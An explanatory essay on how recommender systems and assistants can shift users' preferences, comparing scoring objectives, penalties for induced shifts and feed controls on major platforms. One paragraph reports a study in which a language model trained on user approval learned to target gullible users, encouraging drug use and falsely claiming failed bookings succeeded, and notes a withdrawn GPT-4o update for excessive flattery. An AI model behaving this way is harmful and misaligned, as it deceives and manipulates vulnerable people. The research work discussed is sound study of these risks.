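The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an endless series of steps, when the system follows policy π from state s with the person in cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps

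Let s₀ be the starting state, s_I the state just after the influencing action, and π_N any policy that never influences the person. Suppose that some policy π satisfies the following condition for a positive number ε:

r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max over π_N of r̄(π_N, s₀, θ_N) > ε

If the system can get more reward per step on average from the influenced person than it could ever get from the natural one, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises U_RT influences the person. The proof uses the fact that getting the person into the influenced state takes a limited number of steps, so the reward lost in doing so is also limited. The advantage afterwards keeps adding up, and over a long enough horizon it exceeds that loss.

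Bob falls just outside the theorem because he reverts to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. The system still gains by influencing him, which is possible because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The requirement that users never revert is still the hardest to accept for real people. For example, the gain in overall use after the sleep-reminder campaign faded within two months. If influence wears off, the system has to keep giving something up to renew it, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the system gains overall.

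The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is harmful. A listener who learns to love jazz and then listens more could satisfy the condition just as Bob does. The theorem also doesn't imply that a real system will find the best policy, since training often produces a worse one.

### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

The obvious remedy is to shorten the horizon, the number of future steps that count in a system's training. This works in Bob's case, because doing nothing is the best policy over a horizon of one or two steps. A short horizon also keeps training from rewarding slow strategies from start to finish. If changing someone's mind takes 50 steps, a system whose training counts only ten can't complete the strategy in training and be rewarded for it.

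Clickbait is different because the gain comes first and the loss later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a trusting reader responds more strongly to clickbait than to news, but then becomes disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gives news a 2 and clickbait a 3, and that a disillusioned reader gives everything a 1 from then on. A myopic system picks clickbait because 3 is more than 2. After ten steps it has collected 3 + 9 = 12, while a system that showed only news would have collected 20. The myopic system has influenced the reader for the worse and also done badly by its own measure.

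A system that plans all ten steps mostly avoids this trap. Its best policy is to show news nine times and then clickbait once, when no later step depends on the user's trust, for a total of 21. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its tests succeeded.

But a longer horizon that removes the incentive for clickbait may also make other strategies possible. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender that gives up clickbait when its horizon grows and then learns how to make people addicted. A strategy can also be optimal at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In one of their constructed examples, influencing the person gives the system a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the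 person at all. Influence is possible but worse than doing nothing for horizons of two to five steps, the best policy from six to 15, and worse again from 16 onwards. An engineer who found a problem at ten steps could fix it by shortening or lengthening the horizon enough, but the same change might create an incentive for a different kind of influence.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session and picking the video with the highest prediction. The choice was myopic in form, but the prediction covered the rest of the session, including the effects of the system's own later recommendations. Each time engineers deploy such a ranker, record what users do and retrain it on the results, the predictions come to reflect the latest ranker's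 behaviour, and the next ranker improves on it. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle ends at the same policy that reinforcement learning is meant to find. The system's real horizon is therefore about as long as the longest period that the predicted quantity covers.

They add that accurate predictions of this kind are hard to make, that users and content keep changing, and that real feeds also filter and reorder the results, all of which may weaken the effect. Still, the fact that a platform's ranker scores one video at a time doesn't establish that it is short-sighted.

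### What is known about deployed feeds

The main objection to this argument is that its evidence comes from theorems and simulations. The simulated users change because researchers gave them rules for changing, and the programs discover the gain from changing them because the worlds they explore are tiny. In 2022, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* conceded that nobody had measured the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real long-horizon recommenders discover harmful strategies. They also reported that most recommenders in use optimised engagement only over the short term.

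*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* cites work on long-horizon training led by YouTube and Meta, among others, and says that such training has significantly improved performance on real platforms. But that improvement doesn't show whether the rankers got better at finding what people already liked or made people easier to engage.

Defenders of the theory can also reply that outsiders are badly placed to look for evidence. Platforms rarely publish what they train their rankers to maximise or over what period, and they hold nearly all the data about how users change. The decisive experiment would randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon ranker for months, which only a platform could easily do. If the long-horizon group moved further towards the tastes that bring in the most engagement, that would be strong evidence that the training had rewarded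 influence. The platforms' secrecy makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that the influence occurs.

The audits and experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier leave the question open. The TikTok audit's scripted accounts had no tastes to change, and in the experiments on an imitation of YouTube, no system was learning from its effect on the participants. Those experiments are still indirectly relevant to the theory, because if people's political opinions hardly move in a single session, a ranker would need a long horizon and a lot of data to gain from moving them. X's published score is myopic in form, which is some evidence against long-horizon ranking on that platform, subject to the doubts about what counts as myopic.

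Researchers can test the same incentive more directly in chatbots, because they can train one themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use in users who wanted to hear it and told others that failed bookings had gone through. When only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. These conversations lasted a single turn, so the targeting did not need a long horizon. Adding safety training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler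 manipulation. The simulated users were also language models, and Williams and colleagues claim only that a minority of real people might plausibly give similar feedback. A milder problem later appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

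## Whose judgement should count when preferences change

A ranker trained on engagement is scored by what users click at the time, so it can raise its score by first changing what they want. To remove that incentive, an engineer has to score it by the preferences of some other version of the user. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Alice to show why choosing that version is hard. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore all that and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule either this request or the earlier instruction she gave in anticipation of it.

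### Eight ways to score a system

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the user scores the system's actions. They test the objectives on several invented people, including Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy videos, and the reader who loses trust in a feed after it serves clickbait. Derek, a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could push him into becoming one, but he would then hate the life.

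The table shows the best policy for each of them. Bob starts out as his natural self.

| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that moment | Conspiracies | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Myopic reward | The user at that moment, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
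| Final reward | The user at the end | Conspiracies | Pushes him until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that moment, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
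| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The reason for trusting the present self is that it is the one experiencing the moment. Real-time reward is based on that reasoning, but it fails with Bob because, over three or more steps, the system gets more reward by changing the preferences used to judge it. Myopic reward removes the planning but favours clickbait. It also doesn't help Bob if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, since it gives him what he now wants.

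People often understand an experience better once it is over. A student may resent a hard course and be grateful for it a year later. Final reward therefore scores the whole period by the person's preferences at the end. But the system can determine what those preferences will be, and final reward puts no limit on that influence. The natural Bob scores the first conspiracy video −100, which at least counts against showing it under real-time reward but is ignored under final reward. That single video turns him into someone who scores it 100, while leaving him alone yields a reward of 10, so the system gets more reward by changing him even when it plans only one step.

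### Lock-in

Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences seems to remove the system's incentive to change them, since no later change can raise the score, but it also ignores changes that the user has good reason to make. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. It will then show him conspiracy content indefinitely, and if he loses interest, its best policy is to revive that interest, whatever he now says. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept them from changing, he will give the same answers again.

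Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek is ambitious and wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him writing. This makes him unhappy, and he would now score every further step at −10, but initial reward counts only his original preferences.

A system that keeps updating can still hold back changes in people's values if it updates slowly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values. At every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the user's current values, while its influence moves those values part of the way towards the estimate.

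Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's values move from 0 to 1 while the assistant's estimate is still 0. At each step, the assistant's estimate moves 10% of the gap towards the user's values, and the user's values move 50% of the gap back towards the estimate. Without other influences, they meet at about 0.17, so the person keeps only a sixth of the change. If the assistant's estimate also moves 50% of the gap, they meet at 0.5. The full model adds friends, random exploration and a changing society, and Tomašev and colleagues find that more adaptive assistants reduce the risk of lock-in. They also describe a "trust trap", in which the user and assistant agree so well that the user keeps relying on it after both have failed to keep up with changes in the world. These results come from a mathematical model, and how strongly an assistant would pull real people's values is unknown.

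### The unaided self, the ideal self and the unanimous vote

Tastes change even without a feed, so another option is to use the preferences the user would have developed if the system had never existed. The natural shifts reward scores each step by those preferences, which protects Bob and still allows for ordinary growth. But the hypothetical user may never match the actual one. Without clickbait, the news reader would have stayed trusting, and under the scores used earlier, a trusting reader values ten pieces of clickbait at 30 and ten pieces of news at 20. A system maximizing this reward would therefore show clickbait throughout, even though the actual reader is disillusioned after the first piece.

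Constrained real-time reward adds a rule that the user's preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the system's influence. This excludes harmful influence by definition, but it also excludes harmless influence, such as introducing someone to jazz. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing.

Privileged reward lets the designer name one self as the correct judge. This could be an idealised self, which is clearly appealing in a case like Bob's, where the later self may be misinformed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The philosopher Roderick Firth had suggested in 1952 that the right judge of ethical questions would be an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. Nobody can collect ratings from such a person, so the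 designer has to guess them, and the guesses will probably resemble the designer's own opinions. Even a well-chosen judge doesn't rule out an outcome like Derek's, since a system that privileges his ambitious self will still make him miserable.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and it avoids choosing a judge by giving every self a veto. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

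EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every self θ that the person could become

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that self θ would expect to give policy π. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either one. Bob's natural self vetoes every conspiracy video, so the system can only leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will be the only option in many settings. Even an unlikely self has a veto, as does one that would exist only because of manipulation, and a feed could turn a person into a great many selves.

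One compromise is to count several selves at once. Tomašev and colleagues summarise the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's view that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. Someone must set the weights, and the different selves' scores must be on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues also worry about "strategic voting" between selves. If the natural Bob knew that a system would add his scores to those of the Bob he might become, he would have reason to answer −10,000 instead of −100.

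### Penalising unnatural shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* turns the idea of an unaided self into a quantity that engineers could calculate before they release a ranker. The method has five steps:

1. Collect records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. They then train the network until its inferred preferences, combined with the rule, predict what users really picked.
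3. Predict the effect of a new ranker. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new ranker offers a list, the model simulates a choice, and that choice joins the history. Repeating the cycle shows where the ranker would take people.
4. Compare the result with "safe" preferences. One version holds the user's initial preferences fixed. The other uses "natural" shifts, defined as the way preferences would move if the user saw randomly chosen recommendations.
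5. Train a ranker that loses points for departing from the safe preferences.

The distance between the two courses of preferences is

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe], summed over all steps t

The item the user picks at step t is x_t, their preferences at that step are u_t, and u_t^safe are the preferences they would have had on the safe course. Each product is the engagement value of the item under one set of preferences, and E takes the average over possible outcomes. If every pick is worth 0.9 under the user's actual preferences and 0.3 under their safe-course preferences, ten picks give a distance of 6. D therefore measures how much the ranker's success depends on having changed its users. A change of taste would add no penalty if the items picked were worth the same under both sets of preferences.

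The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose preferences tended to drift towards whatever made future recommendations more enjoyable. The simulation included two regions where users choose less randomly, so a ranker could raise engagement by moving people there. The penalised rankers gave equal weight to three measures: ordinary engagement, the same picks scored by users' initial preferences, and the same picks scored by their preferences as they would have shifted naturally.

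| Ranker | Engagement | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural shifts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon ranker got the most engagement, but from items that users would have found worthless before their preferences changed. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, though few platforms would agree. The penalised ranker's higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to maximise that sum.

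The method faces a harder test when engineers have only the learned model of users, as they would in practice. When the researchers checked rankers trained on that model against the true simulated users, the rankers scored 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. However, the learned model overrated the unpenalised ranker in the table, giving it a sum of 8.91 instead of 6.33, so a platform that relied on the model for evaluation would have underestimated the problem. The model still rated the penalised rankers well above the unpenalised ones.

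The weakest part is the random feed. The researchers wanted to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see all available content and had full control over what they became. No such person exists, so they used random recommendations, which at least removed the ranker's influence. But people without a recommender ask friends or read a newspaper rather than watch random videos. A random feed also reflects whatever creators upload most.

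Random recommendations also change people's preferences. In the simulation, they moved users towards the region opposite the one the long-horizon ranker favoured. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites a proof by Hązła and colleagues that a population shown the same randomly chosen content almost certainly splits into two opposed camps in the long run, if people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. Penalising a ranker for departing from the preferences that random content would produce would therefore penalise it for preventing this split.

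### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern prefer a different target, which is to leave people's preferences roughly unchanged. They represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1, and measure the user's liking for the item by p · q, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. After each recommendation, the preferences move:

new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

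The number η sets how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, p turns towards it, and if they dislike it, p turns away.

In this model, a recommender can please a user almost trivially by finding any item they like even slightly and showing it repeatedly. With η at 0.1 and an initial liking of 0.5, the liking reaches 0.83 after ten showings and more than 0.99 after thirty. The recommender gets nearly perfect ratings despite having learned almost nothing about the user. A platform that cites high satisfaction scores would have to show that it isn't doing this.

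If a feed always shows the item closest to a user's initial preferences, those preferences still drift the rest of the way to that item. Dean and Morgenstern propose drawing at random from several items around the user's starting point, with probabilities chosen so that the items' effects on the user's preferences cancel out on average. Someone whose taste lies between bread-making and cake decoration would get a calculated mixture of both. Dean and Morgenstern prove that with a suitable mixture the total departure from the initial preferences grows only logarithmically with time, whereas with a single fixed item it grows linearly. The proof assumes a rich enough choice of items, good knowledge of the user's initial preferences, and users who become less impressionable over time.

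This aim is modest, and sensible for, say, political opinions. As a general rule, it locks people into the preferences they already have, so a listener who would have come to love jazz never does, and someone who arrives with an unhealthy preoccupation keeps it. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that preferences may also change from within, which their model leaves out.

### Preferences about preferences

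Ashton and Franklin think all such baselines miss what matters, which is whether the person welcomes the change. They argue that a recommender should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have. Someone may enjoy a film and be happy that they do, or enjoy it as a guilty pleasure and wish they didn't, but their clicks would be the same in both cases. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. A recommender that respected his current taste would keep him from learning to like them.

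People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Someone may welcome a new interest that came from reading widely, but not the same interest if an app planted it. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent beforehand, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This requires the recommender to predict how an item will change someone, and the best available predictions come from simulations like the one above.

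Meta-preferences would distinguish several cases that the eight objectives do not. The jazz listener approves of their new taste, while the late-night viewer disapproves of their appetite for quarrels. Meta-preferences also tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, although a serious illness can change them, and so could a system. People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences, and so on without limit, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

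Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Economists and philosophers have proposed "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of bias or ignorance, and meta-preferences are meant to do a similar job. But someone must first decide what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unreliable, and preferences alone can't settle that. Edelman and colleagues would rather represent values directly, along with people's reasons for them, so that a system could tell a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling. They admit this is still mostly theoretical. Meta-preferences remain useful despite the objection, since a person's regret is still evidence, but collecting more preferences won't remove the need for judgement.

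### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that judgement is unavoidable and try to write it into rules. They start from three claims about preferences. Preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They change over time. And people construct them partly through interaction, including the interaction in which someone asks them what they prefer. If that is right, no finished set of preferences is waiting for a platform to discover it. Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

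- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't cause much conflict between the layers, such as between tonight's wants and long-term values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person at the end shouldn't regret the course that events took.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
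- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The baseline for bounded influence depends on the setting. For many systems it could be minimal intervention, while for a teaching program it could be the influence of a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the gap at step t between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, the limit is

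Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the total influence allowed, and δ_max is meant to limit the speed of change. As written, δ_max caps the size of the gap at any moment, but not how fast it opens. The sum also counts a change again at every later step. If jazz moves a listener's tastes by 0.1 and they stay there, the change uses up 0.1 of the allowance at each step for as long as the listener enjoys jazz. A brief obsession uses much less. This seems backwards when the listener welcomes the lasting change.

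Reflective endorsement alone would have the same weakness as final reward, because a convert to a conspiracy theory will endorse the conversion. Epistemic integrity is the more promising safeguard in that case, as long as the platform can tell a factual error from an unpopular opinion. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test. Their own scheme avoids that result by leaving the hard choices open, including the values of B and δ_max, the baseline and how to measure the layers. They present it as a sketch and haven't tested it on users.

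Kanwal and Tran call their five limits "meta-preferences", but they use the term differently from Ashton and Franklin, whose meta-preferences belong to the user. The designer sets the five limits and imposes them on everybody.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good and against their wishes. A platform that serves people's idealised selves, or decides that a conspiracy theorist's wishes don't count, could be accused of paternalism.

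Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with Diana as she is after the influence and with Bob as he was before it. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the states, actions and scores are identical in the two cases. To treat them differently, somebody has to decide that exercise improves Diana and that conspiracy theories don't improve Bob.

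Defenders can rightly reply that every feed influences people, because any order of posts favours some interests over others. Ranking by engagement already implicitly favours the present self, and Carroll and colleagues add that ignoring preference change doesn't prevent it. But the fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't establish who may choose its direction, just as having to arrange the shelves somehow doesn't entitle a shop owner to plan customers' diets.

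Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately shape preferences in moral education, public health and the treatment of addiction. They think a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing path involves addiction or violence. But schools and clinics are usually accountable to parents, patients or voters, while a feed is run by a company that earns more when people stay longer, which is a good reason to give it less latitude than a doctor.

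The most persuasive reply is that carrying out someone's own standing wish isn't paternalistic. If the late-night viewer asks for no quarrels after eleven and the platform obeys, it hasn't imposed anything. But this reply no longer works if the viewer wants the quarrels back at midnight, because the platform then faces the same choice as Alice's assistant.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. That comparison is only partly fair, because a friend usually knows far more about a person than a click log contains, and the person can tell the friend to stop.

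### Letting the person decide

The argument for user control starts from that last difference. If no formula can settle which self should count, a platform could let users steer the ranking and decide for themselves. Diana could turn her nudges on and Bob could turn conspiracy videos off, without the company having to take a position on exercise. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this view in their example of a system that changes someone who, before and after the change, would rather be left alone. They think the person, not the system, should make the final comparison between their different selves. Kanwal and Tran's rule about keeping options open also supports user control.

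The argument for user control assumes that people know roughly what they want and can predict how a setting will change their feed. It also assumes that the wish they express is their own, although a user who has already become a conspiracy theorist would use the same control to ask for more conspiracy content. Finally, it assumes that the person using the control is the right one to decide. But someone may choose a setting in the morning and want to undo it at midnight. Letting them undo it in a second favours the later choice, while making them wait a day favours the earlier one, so the control's designer still has to pick between them.

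## The forms of user control over ranking

A feed control is any tool that lets a user deliberately change how a platform ranks or filters their feed. Most large platforms offer several. The late-night viewer who regrets watching quarrels can tap "Not Interested" on a clip, hide posts that contain certain words, reduce how often a topic appears, or type a request for fewer arguments. Some of these tools give users much more control than others.

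Four tests show how much control a setting gives the viewer. First, the viewer must be able to express what they actually want, and a menu of topics such as sports and travel has no option for "no quarrels after eleven". Second, the ranking must change to match the request, so that quarrels become rarer. Third, the viewer must be able to check that the request had this effect, which is difficult because the feed changes with every refresh anyway. Fourth, the effect must last until the viewer withdraws the request, not just until a timer runs out or the app restarts.

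Blocking an account comes close to passing all four tests. The wish is simple, the posts disappear, the app keeps a list of blocked accounts, and the block stays until the user lifts it. Most wishes about a feed are vaguer, and the tools for them usually fail at least one test. The tests don't measure whether a wish is wise or whether it came from using the feed.

### What the tools change

The narrowest controls act on single posts. On Facebook, tapping the X in the corner of a post hides it. According to Meta's *User Control*, a list of the company's tools updated in March 2026, this also trains the system to deliver fewer similar posts. The system has to infer what counts as similar, so hiding a video of a quarrel in a bakery could lead to fewer videos of quarrels or fewer videos of bakeries. Facebook has also offered "Show more" and "Show less" buttons. According to Search Engine Land's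 *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed*, "Show more" temporarily raised a post's ranking score and "Show less" lowered it.

Topic controls cover many posts at once. TikTok's Manage Topics, launched in 2024, has sliders for topics such as dance, food and current affairs. An information button shows what each topic covers, and "Creative arts" includes painting and graphic design, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). In 2025 TikTok added keyword filters that also catch related words, so filtering out "remodeling" also hides posts about "renovation". Meta's Hidden Words list is more literal. A vegetarian who enters "meat" and "steak" can predict fairly well what it will hide, but may still see posts about brisket. TikTok's filter catches more, but its users have less idea of what it hides.

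Neither company has a topic for quarrels, because a quarrel is a matter of tone and can occur under any subject. Controls over value weights are meant to handle such preferences by letting a user make a quality such as calm or usefulness count for more, whatever the post is about. Gobo, which the MIT Media Lab released in 2017, had sliders for qualities including rudeness and seriousness. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built *Alexandria*, a browser extension that re-ranks X's feed using any of 78 values they had collected from the research literature. A language model judges how far each post expresses them.

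Users can also describe in words the whole feed they want, as on YouTube, or choose a different ranker. X lets people switch between For You and a feed of the accounts they follow. Bluesky, a social network that opens its data to outside developers, lets users choose among feeds that other people have built.

The last kind of control switches personalisation off. Facebook and Instagram users can switch to a newest-first feed of followed accounts, or snooze suggested posts for 30 days. Personalisation is more awkward to switch off for reels, the short videos on Meta's apps. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* advises people who want non-personalised reels to use the search box in the Feeds tab, which only helps those who already know what they are looking for.

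| What the user changes | Example of a wish | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A single post | "Not this clip" | Which other posts resemble it |
| A topic | "Less current affairs" | Which topics exist and what belongs to them |
| The weight on a value | "Calmer posts" | How to recognise calm |
| A feed described in words | "Short bread lessons for beginners" | How to interpret the words |
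| The ranker | "Use this other feed" | Which rankers can connect, and to what data |
| Personalisation | "Ignore my history" | What to show instead, and where to put the switch |

The table is ordered roughly from small changes to large ones, but a larger change doesn't always give the user more control. When the late-night viewer turns personalisation off, the ranker stops using their weakness for quarrels, but they also lose any way to ask for content about bread.

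### How a request enters a score

A ranker sorts posts by score, so a request has to become a number before it can change the order. Suppose a user has asked for more baking and two posts are competing for the top place. Post A is a street quarrel outside a bakery, with predicted engagement of 0.30. On a scale from 0 to 1, it matches the request at 0.1. Post B is a bread lesson with predicted engagement of 0.20 and a match of 0.9. The platform multiplies the match by a weight, w, and adds the result to the predicted engagement:

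Score = predicted engagement + w × match

Post A scores 0.30 + 0.1w and post B scores 0.20 + 0.9w, so B ranks above A when 0.8w > 0.10, or w > 0.125.

| Weight on the request (w) | Post A (quarrel) | Post B (bread lesson) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | A |
| 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | B |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | B |

In the second row, the request raises the bread lesson's score by 45%, but the quarrel still ranks first. A company could therefore truthfully say that its ranking uses people's requests even if the order of these two posts didn't change.

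The weight w needed to rank B above another clip is the gap in engagement divided by the gap in match, so it depends on the other clip. For the bread lesson to outrank a quarrel with predicted engagement of 0.80 and no match, w must be above 0.67. A platform that set w at 0.20 would follow the request when the alternative was mildly interesting and ignore it when the alternative was gripping. This setting would not suit the late-night viewer, who needs help mainly with the gripping clips.

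A very high weight causes a different problem, because small differences in match can then outweigh large differences in predicted engagement. At w = 5, a tedious lesson with a perfect match and predicted engagement of 0.02 scores 5.02, while an excellent one with a match of 0.9 and predicted engagement of 0.40 scores 4.90. The match is only a model's estimate, and a difference of 0.1 may be only error. So there is no correct value of w, and a user who has asked for baking might reasonably want a higher w on some evenings than on others.

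Platforms can also apply a request as a filter. If the system removes every post whose match with the request is below 0.5 before it ranks the rest, a quarrel below that threshold cannot appear in the feed, however much engagement the system predicts for it. A filter follows the request more strictly, but it also removes any bread lesson that the model wrongly scores too low, and the user cannot see that it is missing.

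Weights and filters can't promote a post that isn't among the candidates. X searches for posts similar to what a user has engaged with, so a person who has never watched anything about baking may have no bread lessons among the few thousand candidates. To meet a request for something new, the system has to change that search as well as the scoring.

User control is weakest when the ranker treats a request as one more piece of evidence about the user's taste, as X's does with "Not Interested". A tap on the button can influence later predictions, but the user's other behavior can outweigh it, whereas an instruction would apply regardless of that behavior. If the user taps the button on one quarrel and then watches the next six to the end, the model may still predict that they like quarrels.

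### Who sets the weight

The platform sets w and seldom discloses its value. When Meta introduced typed requests on Threads, its text-based network, it did not reveal how the system weighs them against other signals. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* adds that Meta also did not explain how the system handles conflicting requests. TikTok's sliders let the user set something like a w for each topic, but TikTok decides how much each notch changes the feed.

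Even if a platform publishes a weight, the weight's effect could change. Meta explains in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, that its models and the signals they use change frequently. If a new model doubled all the engagement predictions, a w of 0.20 would have half as much effect as before, even though neither the user nor the company had changed it. A promise about results would be easier to check. For instance, a platform could guarantee that at least seven of the next ten posts will be about the requested topic, and anyone could verify this by counting the posts.

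Companies have a commercial reason to honour requests up to a point. A person who types "more podcasts" gives the ranker useful information, and Ammon News describes customisable feeds as a way for platforms to boost engagement. A company that chose w by testing which value kept people watching longest would probably choose a value above zero, but it would count requests only to the extent that they predicted engagement. A w chosen this way would work worst for requests that go against the user's own clicks, which are the ones that most need support. A company might still accept shorter sessions if it thought that frustrated users would otherwise leave, so we can't infer from this incentive what any particular platform does.

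YouTube says on its help page for custom feeds that it is closely monitoring their effect on views, watch time and revenue. This is normal for a service that pays video creators according to their audience, but it also means YouTube is judging the control partly by the measures the control might be meant to override.

### What the large platforms offer

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Instagram, Threads, YouTube and Facebook all introduced tools that accept typed requests. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave his reasons in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He wrote that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want, and that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts they never chose to follow. He also defended the shift to recommendations, arguing that these apps would matter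 much less without them.

Instagram's tool, Your Algorithm, opened for Reels in the US on 10 December 2025, spread to the Explore page in April 2026 and reached the main feed on 10 June. By then it was available worldwide in English. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes how a language model summarizes the topics that influence a person's recommendations. The user can type in topics they want to see more or less of, and a change made in one part of the app applies everywhere. Instagram bases the first version of this summary on what the person has done in the app (Hutchinson, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, 2026), so users start by editing the company's inferences about them.

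Instagram has done more than most to let people check the result. It labels posts that it recommends because of a listed interest, for example "From Running". The label shows that the interest had some effect, but not how many running posts would have appeared anyway. Someone who asked for less of a topic gets no equivalent, because Instagram can't label posts it doesn't show.

The tool doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to the headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. This omission is odd, given that Mosseri's own account of lost agency begins with feeds full of posts from strangers. People who want more from accounts they follow can use a separate newest-first feed or a Favorites feed for chosen accounts, but they can't change the balance of the feed they see by default. In late June 2026, Instagram was testing easier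 ways to open the tool, including a panel that appears when the user drags the home screen down. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, judged that the experiments failed to address some of users' biggest requests.

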